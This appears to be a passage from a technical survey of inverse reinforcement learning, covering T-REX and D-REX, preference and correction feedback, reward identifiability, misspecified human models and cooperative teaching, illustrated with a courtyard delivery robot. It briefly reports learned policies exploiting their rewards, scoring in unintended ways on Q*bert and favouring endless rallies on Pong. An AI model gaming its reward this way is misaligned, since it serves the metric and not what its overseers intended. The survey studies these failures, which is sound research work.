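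### Outperforming the teacher

Answering questions throughout training takes a person hours. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a ranking of existing demonstrations. Its method, trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), uses the two-option formula to train a reward network to give higher-ranked demonstrations a higher total reward. It then trains a policy on that reward, with no further human input.

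A ranking can lead to better behaviour than any of the demonstrations. Suppose the courtyard has paved routes of 3, 5, 6 and 8 minutes, and a clumsy user demonstrates only the last three. These trips average 6.3 minutes, while the four available routes average 5.5, so a maximum-entropy fit puts a positive weight on minutes, as if the user enjoyed long trips. If the user also ranks faster trips above slower ones, only a negative weight on minutes fits the ranking, and the robot takes the 3-minute route, which the user never demonstrated. The ranking also rules out the zero reward, which would make both outcomes of every comparison equally likely.

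T-REX compares short pieces of demonstrations so that a few demonstrations provide enough training examples. It labels the piece from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. Many of these labels are wrong, because a better demonstration isn't better at every point, but the errors partly average out. The Atari tests used 12 demonstrations per game and about 6,000 pairs of pieces. The demonstrations came from a program that was still learning to play, and were ranked by their true scores.

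D-REX, introduced in the paper on automatically ranked demonstrations, does not need people to rank the demonstrations. It clones the demonstrator's policy, then makes the clone take random actions with probability ε, and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. For Atari, it trains the clone on ten unranked demonstrations and runs it 20 times at each of five noise levels. T-REX then learns a reward from the resulting 100 trajectories, ranked by noise level. The reward gives negative weight to features that become more common with noise, and little or no weight to features that noise does not affect.

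| Game | T-REX test, best demonstration | T-REX | D-REX test, best demonstration | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

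T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. D-REX beat it in six of seven games and on two simulated robots, scoring 2,072 on the hopper against the demonstration's 1,168, and 973 on the half-cheetah against 188. GAIL did better than D-REX on the hopper, with 2,700, but far worse on most of the games. The figures for T-REX and D-REX are the best of three training runs, which favours them.

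On Q*bert, both policies found a way to score repeatedly that appeared in none of the demonstrations, and T-REX's learned reward agreed poorly with the true one, so the scores don't show that the method learned to play the game as intended. On Pong, T-REX learned to favor long games without a clear winner, like the endless rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw when they collected all their answers early. Both programs trained a policy on a reward that nobody corrected afterwards. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of T-REX and D-REX, since the policy can reach states that no demonstration contained. It also questions the assumption that noise always makes a policy worse. Performance did fall almost steadily as noise increased in the nine tasks that Brown and colleagues tested for D-REX, but a robot that tends to get stuck in a corner might do better with a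 few random moves.

T-REX was also tested with rankings made by people. Six online workers watched both videos in each pair of demonstrations and chose the better one. The majority choice was correct 63 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In a separate test, it learned from correctly ranked demonstrations by novice players and beat the best player in three of five games.

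Brown and colleagues also proved, in the D-REX paper, when a robot is certain to outperform its teacher. The teacher's total reward must fall short of the best possible by more than

ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ)

where ‖ε‖ is the largest error in the learned reward of any state and ε_Φ measures how far the robot's feature counts are from those of the best policy. With γ = 0.9 and a reward that is wrong by at most 0.05 per state, the second term is 1. A teacher who is only 0.5 short of the best may still be better than the robot. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and nobody can check it without the true reward.

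They showed that a full ranking of policies never leaves more ambiguity about the weights than the best policy alone. If the comparisons cut the space of weights at random, each one halves the remaining volume on average, so seven are enough to remove 99 per cent of it. But with five features, a region with 1 per cent of the volume can still be 40 per cent as wide as the original in every direction. The comparisons a robot can offer are also not random.

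### Demonstrations first, then questions

A demonstration contains a lot of information, while the answer to a comparison between two behaviours contains at most one bit, but the robot can choose which behaviours to compare. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) use demonstrations to get a rough distribution over rewards and then refine it with comparisons. The demonstrations also guide the choice of questions, so the robot does not ask about behaviour that the user has already ruled out.

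One well-chosen question can separate the two candidate rewards in the table of questions better than the user's ten trips do. The trips are about 1.5 times as probable if the user finds a crossing as bad as 4 extra minutes as they are if the user finds it as bad as 2. After seeing them, the robot therefore gives the 4-minute reward a probability of 59 per cent and the 2-minute reward 41 per cent. If it then asks the user to choose between three crossings and nine extra minutes, and the user chooses the crossings, the probability of the 2-minute reward rises to 93 per cent. The trips are still useful because they have already ruled out most other rewards, such as one under which the user doesn't mind the grass at all.

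Palan and colleagues found that combining demonstrations with comparisons took fewer questions than comparisons alone in simulation, and that users rated the combination as better at learning what they wanted than a standard inverse reinforcement learning method. In 2022 Erdem Bıyık and colleagues extended the idea by choosing questions for information gain, and tested it on a Fetch robot, a wheeled base with one arm. The demonstrations should come first, since a robot can choose useful questions only when it already has some idea of the reward.

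### Corrections and a common formula

People also reveal preferences when they interfere with a robot. A conventional controller treats a push as a disturbance and returns to its plan. In 2017 Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues treated the push as information about the reward. Their program infers the intended trajectory from the push, then shifts the reward weights towards that trajectory's feature counts and away from those of the original plan.

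Suppose the robot's weights on minutes and crossings are (−1, −0.5), which favor the short route, and the user pushes it off the grass and onto the paving. The paved route takes one more minute and has one fewer crossing, so with a step size of 0.5 the weights become (−0.5, −1). The paved route now has a reward of −1.5 and the short one −2, so the robot stays on the paving. But the weight on minutes has also halved, although the user may have been thinking only of the grass. Bajcsy's group later tried changing only the weight of the one feature the person most probably meant to correct.

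Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put all these kinds of feedback into one formula. The person chooses an option c from a set of options, and each option stands for a trajectory or a distribution over trajectories. The probability of the choice is

P(c) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′))

where R(c) is the average reward of the trajectories that c stands for, β is the person's reliability, and the sum runs over all the options.

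| What the person does | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates | All routes from gate to door | That route |
| Compares | The two routes on offer | That route |
| Pushes the robot | All possible pushes, including none | The route that results |
| Presses the stop button, or doesn't | Stop or carry on | Standing still, or the planned route |
| Gives an instruction | The possible instructions | An average over the routes that fit it |

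For example, "stay off the grass" fits the paved route and the detour, whose average reward under the fitted weights is −4.16. "Cross the grass" fits only the short route, with −5.20. If these are the only two instructions and β is 1, the probability that the user gives the first is 74 per cent. Because every kind of feedback yields a probability, a program can multiply these probabilities and fit one reward to everything the person has done. β may differ between kinds of feedback, since a person may answer a question more carefully than they push a moving arm.

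The stop button shows a gap in the courtyard reward. A robot that stops at the gate before it sets off spends no minutes and crosses no lawn, so its reward is 0, while the paved route has −3.12. The formula predicts that the user will stop the robot 96 per cent of the time. All ten demonstrations ended at the door, so they contain no evidence of how much the user minds a parcel that never arrives. A user who knows about the button and lets the robot go provides some evidence, as long as the designer's list of options includes pressing the button.

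## How much behaviour leaves undetermined, results since 2018

Ten demonstrations are too few to determine a reward, and some uncertainty would remain even after ten million. Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward. Ng and Russell had already shown that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and potential shaping, which changes the reward without changing the optimal policy, had been known since 1999. Later results describe the complete set of rewards that fit the data under each model of how the demonstrator chooses actions.

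### A fitting reward for every value function

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a demonstrator who maximises causal entropy. They assumed that the observer knows the person's policy π, the transition probabilities and the discount factor exactly. Even then, the observer can pick any number v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward makes π the person's best policy and v its soft values:

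r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The formula is the causal-entropy recursion solved for the reward, with a weight of 1 on entropy. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom, one for each state.

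Suppose the robot is either on the paving or on the lawn, and every minute the user sends it to one or the other. From both places the user chooses the paving 80 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.9, three choices of v give these rewards:

| Value of paving, lawn | Paving to paving | Paving to lawn | Lawn to paving | Lawn to lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 1.54, 0 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
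| 0, 10 | −0.22 | −10.61 | 9.78 | −0.61 |

If the paving and the lawn are worth the same, the user dislikes steering towards the lawn. If the paving is worth 1.54 more, the user dislikes the robot being on the lawn, whatever it does next. If the lawn is worth 10 more, the user greatly enjoys taking the robot off the lawn and hates putting it there. All three users choose the paving 80 per cent of the time, so an observer cannot tell them apart, however many trips there are. Each choice reveals only the sum of the reward now and the value later, not how much comes from each.

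Economists who infer people's preferences from sequences of choices had already met the same problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) as well as to Cao and colleagues. Econometricians often remove the ambiguity by setting the reward of one reference action to zero in every state. If moving to the paving always has a reward of zero, the two values must be equal, and moving to the lawn has a reward of −1.39. If the observer instead assumes that the reward depends only on the state, the values must differ by 1.54. Each convention gives a single answer (in the second case, up to a constant), but the data fit both equally well.

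*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to general state and action spaces, including continuous positions and steering angles, so the ambiguity does not come from dividing the world into a few states. For a fixed starting distribution and fixed transition probabilities, behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in situations that never occur.

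### A second environment or discount factor

The three rewards in the table imply different choices for a user who cares less about the future. At γ = 0.5, the user would choose the paving 80 per cent of the time under the first row, 68 per cent under the second and 99.5 per cent under the third. If D is the value of the paving minus the value of the lawn at γ = 0.9, the log odds of choosing the paving at γ = 0.5 are log 4 − 0.4D. An observer who sees the same user at both values of γ can solve for D, and with it the reward, up to a constant added to every step.

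Cao and colleagues proved in general that behaviour in two settings with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities determines the reward up to a constant, provided that the settings differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that they do not differ enough when each has a potential that turns the true reward into the same wrong one. For example, suppose the paving has a left and a right strip, and the second courtyard differs only in which strip an action leads to. A potential that is equal on both strips then changes the reward identically in both courtyards, so the second adds no information about that potential.

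An optimal demonstrator reveals less about their reward than a noisily rational one. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, lists constant rewards, rescaling and uninformative behaviour as separate causes of ambiguity. An observer who sees optimal behaviour in several well-chosen environments can recover a state-only reward up to its scale and a constant. The scale remains unknown because an optimal demonstrator never takes the worse option, however slight the difference. A noisily rational demonstrator sometimes takes it, and how often they do so shows how much worse that option is.

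Cao and colleagues ran a numerical test on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Given the exact policy for a discount factor of γ = 0.95, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were far from the true reward. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the program recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six random starting points, with errors about a tenth as large.

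With a finite number of observations, the two settings also have to be far apart. If the user in the two-place example makes 100 choices at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.5, and the true D is 1.54, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.8. If the second discount factor is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the standard error rises to about 3.5, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

Researchers cannot change a person's discount factor, so in practice the second setting comes from changing the environment or observing another person. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies experts who share a reward but face different dynamics or discount the future differently. The theorem does not apply if the experts' rewards differ, and two neighbours who use the same courtyard may not care equally about the grass.

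### Deadlines and state-only rewards

A known deadline can take the place of a second setting. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kim, Shiragur and colleagues analysed tasks with a fixed number of steps, a reward that does not change over time, and only one possible outcome for each action in each situation. On the last step, the person's choice depends only on the immediate reward. In the two-place example, the last choices therefore reveal the difference between the rewards of the two actions in each place. One step earlier, the choices also depend on what each place is worth with one step to go, which gives the missing difference between the places. Trips of two steps are therefore enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

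For longer tasks, the person must be able to reach every state, and the states must not follow a fixed cycle. The robot on the chessboard fails the second condition, as it did for AIRL. Cao and colleagues showed that d + 1 steps suffice if the person can stay put at the start and reach every state within d steps. If the start instead lies on two loops whose lengths have no common factor, such as 2 and 3, d plus the product of those lengths suffices. They also extended the result to random outcomes and to a known reward at the end. The observer must know the deadline, and the person must plan for it, or the method could infer the wrong reward.

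Assuming that the reward depends only on the state also narrows the choice, and Cao and colleagues showed that observers can test this assumption. Suppose the user chose the paving 80 per cent of the time when starting from the paving but 60 per cent when starting from the lawn. The two choices lead to the same places from either start, so a state-only reward would make the odds equal, and no such reward fits. Cao and colleagues also showed that Fu, Luo and Levine's AIRL can fail to recover a state-only reward even when all states are linked. For example, if outcomes are random and only one action is available, behaviour gives no information about the reward. Linked states are sufficient when outcomes are certain, or when each state offers at least as many independent actions as possible next states.

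### What comparisons add

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. This introduces a further ambiguity, which they call S′-redistribution. For example, the side gate is locked half the time. A reward of −2 for finding it open and −10 for finding it locked averages −6, the same as a reward of −6 in both cases. The user chooses before knowing the outcome, so both rewards predict the same behaviour.

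Their theorems give the changes to the reward that unlimited data of each kind would fail to detect:

| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |
| Noisily rational or causal-entropy behaviour | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trips | Shaping with the same potential at every starting point; rewards of steps that no trip can reach |
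| Noisy comparisons of trip fragments | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of trip fragments | At least the scale, and rewards of impossible steps |
| Choices between gambles over complete trips | As for noisy comparisons of complete trips, plus the scale |

Comparisons of fragments reveal so much because potential shaping cancels only over a complete trip. If a potential is 1 at the corner and 0 at the gate and the door, it adds 1 to the reward for the minute before the corner and subtracts 1 from the reward for the rest of the trip. A person's choices between the two parts would reveal the difference. If fragments can also be empty, one question can measure a reward directly. If a user with a reliability of β = 1 prefers a one-minute drive to no drive 26 per cent of the time, the reward for that minute is about −1.04.

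That result assumes that people are sometimes asked to compare clips of different lengths, which is unusual. Many programs show people clips of equal length, as Christiano and colleagues did, so a constant added to the reward at every step cancels out of every comparison. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on clip length to future work.

Noisy answers are more informative than perfect ones, again because the error rate shows the size of a difference. A user who never errs would rank a 2-minute trip first, a 3-minute trip second and a 10-minute trip last. The robot cannot work out from this ranking whether an even chance of 2 or 10 minutes is better than a certain 3. When outcomes are random, error-free rankings are not always enough to find the best policy, but error-free choices between gambles are. Noise helps only if people err as the exponential formula predicts, because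 otherwise the error rate measures something other than the size of the difference.

Combining two kinds of data reduces ambiguity about the reward only if each kind rules out rewards that the other allows. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguity within one environment, so data from several environments may help more.

### After the dynamics change

The remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless within the environment where the program learned the reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Noisily rational behaviour leaves only the first two undetermined, so it determines the whole ranking, while optimal behaviour determines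 only which policies are best.

Now suppose the caretaker starts leaving the side gate open nine times out of ten. Under the reward of −2 for open and −10 for locked, a trip to the gate is worth −2.8 on average, better than the paved route's −3. Under the reward of −6 for both, the robot stays on the paving. The old behaviour also fits a reward of 14 for open and −26 for locked, since the average at even odds is still −6. At the new odds, that reward makes the trip worth +10 on average.

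Skalse and colleagues proved that this freedom has no limit. For any choice of expected rewards for the actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward fits the original behaviour perfectly and gives exactly those expected rewards in the new environment. The data allow such odd rewards, but a learner need not choose one. A program that can use only minutes and crossings, for example, would never give 14 for an open gate. Its reward would transfer correctly if those features were the right ones, but the demonstrations cannot confirm that they are.

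The theorem applies only to rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible, but potential shaping can still make the reward fail in an environment with different dynamics, which is the problem AIRL addresses.

### The distance between two rewards

Researchers who know the true reward, as in a simulation, need a way to measure how wrong a learned one is. The Euclidean distance between two lists of rewards is a poor measure because it doesn't reflect whether they rank behaviours in the same order. Under the owner's invented weights (−1, −2), the three routes earn −4, −3 and −5. Doubling the weights leaves the ranking unchanged, but the new list is 7.1 away from the original. The weights (−0.01, −0.02) and (0.01, 0.02) give lists only 0.14 apart, yet they rank the routes in opposite orders.

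Skalse and Abate describe a family of measures called STARC (standardised reward comparison), which first remove the differences between rewards that do not affect the ranking of policies. A linear operation removes potential shaping and redistribution. For a single choice among three routes, this can consist of subtracting the average reward. The measures then divide each result by its size to remove the scale, and compute an ordinary distance between the two resulting rewards.

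| Weights on minutes and crossings | Rewards of the three routes | Ordinary distance from the owner's | Standardised distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −4 | −8, −6, −10 | 7.1 | 0 |
| −1, −0.5 | −2.5, −3, −5 | 1.5 | 0.70 |
| 1, 2 | 4, 3, 5 | 14.1 | 2 |

A robot that maximises the reward in the middle row takes the short route and, by the owner's weights, loses 1 out of a possible 2. Skalse and Abate proved that a small standardised distance guarantees a small loss, and that a large distance means the loss is large for some policies. Any other measure with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors. However, the distance is defined for one set of transition probabilities and one discount factor. Two rewards at a distance of zero in the old courtyard can still rank policies differently in the new one, as the rewards for the side gate do.

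### When the person's way of planning is also unknown

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the person turns a reward into behaviour, including the reliability β in the noisily rational model. The maximum-entropy fit to the ten trips gave −1.04 per minute and −3.12 per crossing with β = 1. Halving these weights and setting β = 2 leaves every exponent βR unchanged, so the routes still have probabilities of 10, 80 and 10 per cent. The difference doesn't matter for a robot that only maximises the reward, but it does for a program that adds up the rewards of two users, because the scale of each user's reward affects how much that user's wishes count.

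Positive weights of 1.04 and 3.12 with β = −1 also give 10, 80 and 10. These values describe a person who likes long trips and trampled grass but reliably acts against those preferences. A robot that optimized this reward would avoid the paved route.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as any function that turns a reward into a policy, so a planner includes all of a person's skill, bias and error. Even an observer who knows the person's policy exactly cannot rule out any reward from behaviour alone, because any reward can be paired with a planner that produces that policy regardless of the reward. Whatever policy the robot adopts, its loss under some reward is at least half the greatest loss possible for any policy under any reward. Watching the person in more environments does not necessarily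 help, since someone who maximises a reward and someone who minimises its negative behave identically in all of them.

Scientists often choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so a description of any fitting pair is also, with a few more lines, a description of the policy. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because each consists of the policy and a few extra lines:

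- a reward of zero, and a planner that always produces this policy
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward
- the negative of that reward, and a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward

They argue that a realistic description has to be longer because it must also specify where and how much the person errs. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture. All statements about length also depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the right pair of planner and reward is the shortest. The opposite reward is harder to rule out. Reversing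 the signs of both planner and reward takes a few extra lines in any reasonable language, so the true pair and its reverse are about equally simple.

Such a tie matters for a robot because it has to act on the reward, and a reward and its opposite call for opposite actions. In physics, the tie would not matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, points out that two theories with identical predictions are equally useful for prediction.

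Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about rewards or rationality that observation cannot supply. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Even a modest assumption can resolve much of the ambiguity. In the formula of Jeon, Milli and Dragan, reversing the signs of the reward and of every β fits demonstrations, comparisons and instructions equally well, so extra kinds of feedback do not reveal the sign by themselves. But if the designer assumes that the user answers questions about routes better than chance, the β for answers is positive. The answers then fix the sign of the reward, and the demonstrations show whether the user drives well or badly. The theorem rules out learning without assumptions, but few engineers attempt that, and the practical difficulty is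 that the usual assumptions about people are partly wrong.

### Settling for less, or assuming more

Many applications do not need the true reward. A robot that works in the same courtyard as the demonstrator needs only a reward that ranks good routes highest, and a robot that copies behaviour may need none. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which a follower responds to another player, and similarly seeks only a reward that approximately preserves the follower's best responses. Even such a reward can be impossible to find if the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies.

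Extra assumptions can narrow the set of rewards that fit the behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a sparsity prior, which favours rewards that are mostly zero, and a rank prior, which favours rewards whose table of states and actions combines a few simple patterns. These priors do not always leave only one reward. In the two-place example, a reward of −1.39 for moving to the lawn fits the behaviour, and so does a reward of 1.54 for being on the paving. Both tables have two zeros among their four entries and the same rank.

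Demonstrators of different quality can also supply the missing information. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that each person's distance from the best possible performance is known. Each person then adds a linear constraint on the reward, so the set of fitting rewards shrinks or stays the same as people are added. If the weight on minutes is −1 and an optimal user always takes the paved route, a crossing must be at least as bad as 1 extra minute. If a courier always takes the short route and is known to be at most half a minute's worth below the best, a crossing is at most as bad as 1.5 extra minutes, a limit that the optimal user's choice could not set. One of the paper's two recovery guarantees needs no near-optimal demonstrator, only demonstrators who between them cover enough of the task. The method depends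 on the stated quality of each demonstrator. If the courier is really 2 minutes' worth below the best, the limit of 1.5 is wrong.

The number of samples needed depends on what the program has to learn. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) surveys work on estimating the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits. In 2023 Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues proved a lower bound for programs that may query any state and action. For a task with H steps, S states and A actions, an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ takes at least on the order of

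H³SA (S + log(1/δ)) / ε²

samples. A simple algorithm, which queries every state and action equally often, matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the length of the task takes eight times as many. In large problems, doubling the number of states takes about four times as many. Abbeel and Ng's bound on demonstrations did not depend on the number of states, but it covered only matching the person's performance with a few given features.

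A program that has only recordings cannot determine the feasible set exactly, however many it has, because the recordings don't show where untried actions lead. According to *Reward Compatibility*, researchers have instead defined a smaller set inside the feasible set and a larger one that contains it, and have proved that these are the tightest such sets a program can learn from recordings.

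## Errors in the model of the human and the task, 2016 to the present

The identifiability results assume that the program has the right features and knows how the person plans and which options the person had. When one of these assumptions is false, more data can make the program more confident in the wrong reward.

### A missing feature

Suppose the robot in the courtyard records minutes but cannot detect grass. Maximum entropy then matches only the average trip time, 3.1 minutes, and fits a weight of about −0.16 per minute. The model predicts that the user takes the short, paved and detour routes 40, 34 and 25 per cent of the time, but the user actually took them 10, 80 and 10 per cent of the time. The fit is still perfect by the method's own standard, because the expected minutes equal the demonstrated minutes. A robot that maximises this reward crosses the lawn on every trip, while the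 user crossed it on one trip in ten.

A thousand trips in the same proportions would give the same weight. Leaving out crossings also distorts the weight on time, which was −1.04 per minute when crossings were included. The user often declines the quickest route, so a model with time as its only feature gives a weight that implies the user hardly minds a longer trip.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee fails here too. A random policy with the fitted probabilities takes as many minutes as the user but crosses the lawn four times as often. Under the owner's invented weights of −1 and −2, it earns −3.9 per trip, while the user earns −3.3.

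### People who plan differently

Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled two kinds, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, 100 dollars today beats 110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but 110 dollars in 31 days beats 100 in 30 (3.44 against 3.23). The person therefore plans to wait for the 110 dollars, but takes the 100 when day 30 arrives. With the exponential discount factor γ, the preference would be the same on both dates.

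Suppose that crossing the lawn gives the user a benefit of 1 at once and a regret of 1.5 one step later, and that the user discounts hyperbolically, dividing each value by one plus its delay in steps. Three steps before the gap in the hedge, crossing is worth 1/4 − 1.5/5 = −0.05, so the user plans to stay on the paving. At the gap, it is worth 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25, so the user crosses. A program that assumes a noisily rational user without this bias infers that the benefit outweighs the regret.

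Evans and colleagues distinguish naive planners, who expect to keep their present preferences, from sophisticated planners, who foresee that their preferences will change. In their example, a naive diner takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in there instead. A sophisticated diner takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. Their program computes a joint probability distribution over the person's preferences, beliefs, impatience, randomness and type of planner. When a simulated diner ended up at the doughnut shop in two episodes out of three, the program gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the diner preferred the doughnut shop.

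To check whether such inferences are reasonable, Evans and colleagues showed the three episodes to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought the diner preferred the café. If each person gave one answer, that is 27 out of 50, hardly distinguishable from an even split. Another experiment provides stronger evidence. In it, 120 people who had already seen the diner choose the café twice rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the diner's route.

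Attitudes to risk can also mislead a learner. Suppose the side gate is open nine times out of ten, which makes it 0.2 minutes quicker on average than the paved route, but a cautious user still chooses the paving 80 per cent of the time. Because the user prefers the option that is slower on average, a causal-entropy model with minutes as its only feature fits a weight of +6.9 per minute. A robot that maximised this reward would take the longest route it could find. Skalse and Abate cite 2018 work by Sumeet Singh and colleagues that adapted inverse reinforcement learning to people with different attitudes to risk.

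### Biases that make behaviour more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, described a range of biases as changes to the Bellman equation, which let them simulate biased people and measure how well a program recovers the true reward. These are some of the changes:

| Bias | Change in the person's planning | Effect in the courtyard |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | Bad outcomes seem more probable | The user avoids a gate that is usually open |
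| Illusion of control | The likeliest outcome seems almost certain | The user treats nine times in ten as always |
| Prospect bias | Large gains and losses shrink, and losses may count for more | A 10-minute delay feels 3.5 times as bad as a 1-minute delay |
| Short horizon | Rewards beyond a few steps count for nothing | The user ignores a locked gate until it is close |

The first test used 20 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions each, and 64 possible rewards. The program received up to 30 steps of behaviour and computed the exact probability of each reward. When it had the correct model of the bias, it learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one for at least one strength of every bias except prospect bias, and it learned the most from strong optimism.

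Behaviour gives information about the reward only if it changes with the reward, and rational behaviour often doesn't. In a driving simulation, the program had to tell apart four rewards that differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead merged when they valued speed little, but went off the road to overtake when they valued it a lot.

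| Steps planned ahead | Information gained about the reward | Cosine similarity of the estimated and true weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

The two columns come from different inference methods. With four equally likely rewards, complete knowledge of the reward would be an information gain of log 4 = 1.386. The most short-sighted driver's behavior revealed about half of that, and the best planner's revealed almost none.

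This benefit depends on modelling the person's bias correctly. When Chan and colleagues simulated biased people and the program assumed noisy rationality, its estimates were often worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a person who looks only four steps ahead goes to a small nearby reward without considering a larger one further off, and the program infers that the larger one is not much better. The harm from a wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases.

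An approximate model of the person's bias recovered much of the loss. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias was enough, even at the wrong strength, and a program that confused two kinds of short-sightedness still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. All the people in these tests were simulated, because researchers cannot look up a real person's true reward or assign that person a bias. Real people also combine several biases, which the experiments did not address.

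### Demonstrating and teaching

A person who knows that a robot is watching may behave differently to help it learn. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of making coffee. Making a cup efficiently is a poor lesson, because a good teacher would also show where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. They model this as a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is.

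In one of their examples, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the person's best immediate choice is two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects the person to make the best immediate choice infers that θ is below 0.5, estimates it at the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. At the best equilibrium, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, although this is the best immediate choice only when θ is exactly 0.5.

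Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a grid with 3 or 10 features and 500 random reward functions. The robot used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. One simulated person went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there. The other chose a path whose feature counts would lead the robot to infer the right weights, which meant visiting several good places. The robot lost significantly less reward after the second kind of demonstration. It learned best when its model assumed the person would make a moderate number of mistakes, since a model that assumes perfection cannot distinguish reward functions with the same best path.

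Unlike the simulated teacher, real users seldom know the robot's algorithm. Suppose the user in the courtyard wants to stress avoiding the grass and takes the detour on four trips out of ten, with five paved trips and one short one. The maximum-entropy fit becomes −0.11 per minute and −1.72 per crossing, which implies that the user would spend 15 extra minutes to avoid one crossing, compared with 3 in the original record. The robot has learned that the user wants to avoid the grass, but it has also wrongly learned that the user hardly cares about time.

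### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so a program might learn how a person plans. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a value iteration network, a neural network structured to imitate repeated use of the Bellman equation. The network takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. Training on demonstrations fits the network to the person's way of planning. The network is then held fixed, and the same kind of training can find the reward that best explains a new demonstration.

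Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a program cannot learn the planner and the reward together without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. In one version, they also gave the program the person's reward on some of the tasks, and it learned the planner from those. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the person is close to optimal, so the program started from a network trained to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and rewards together.

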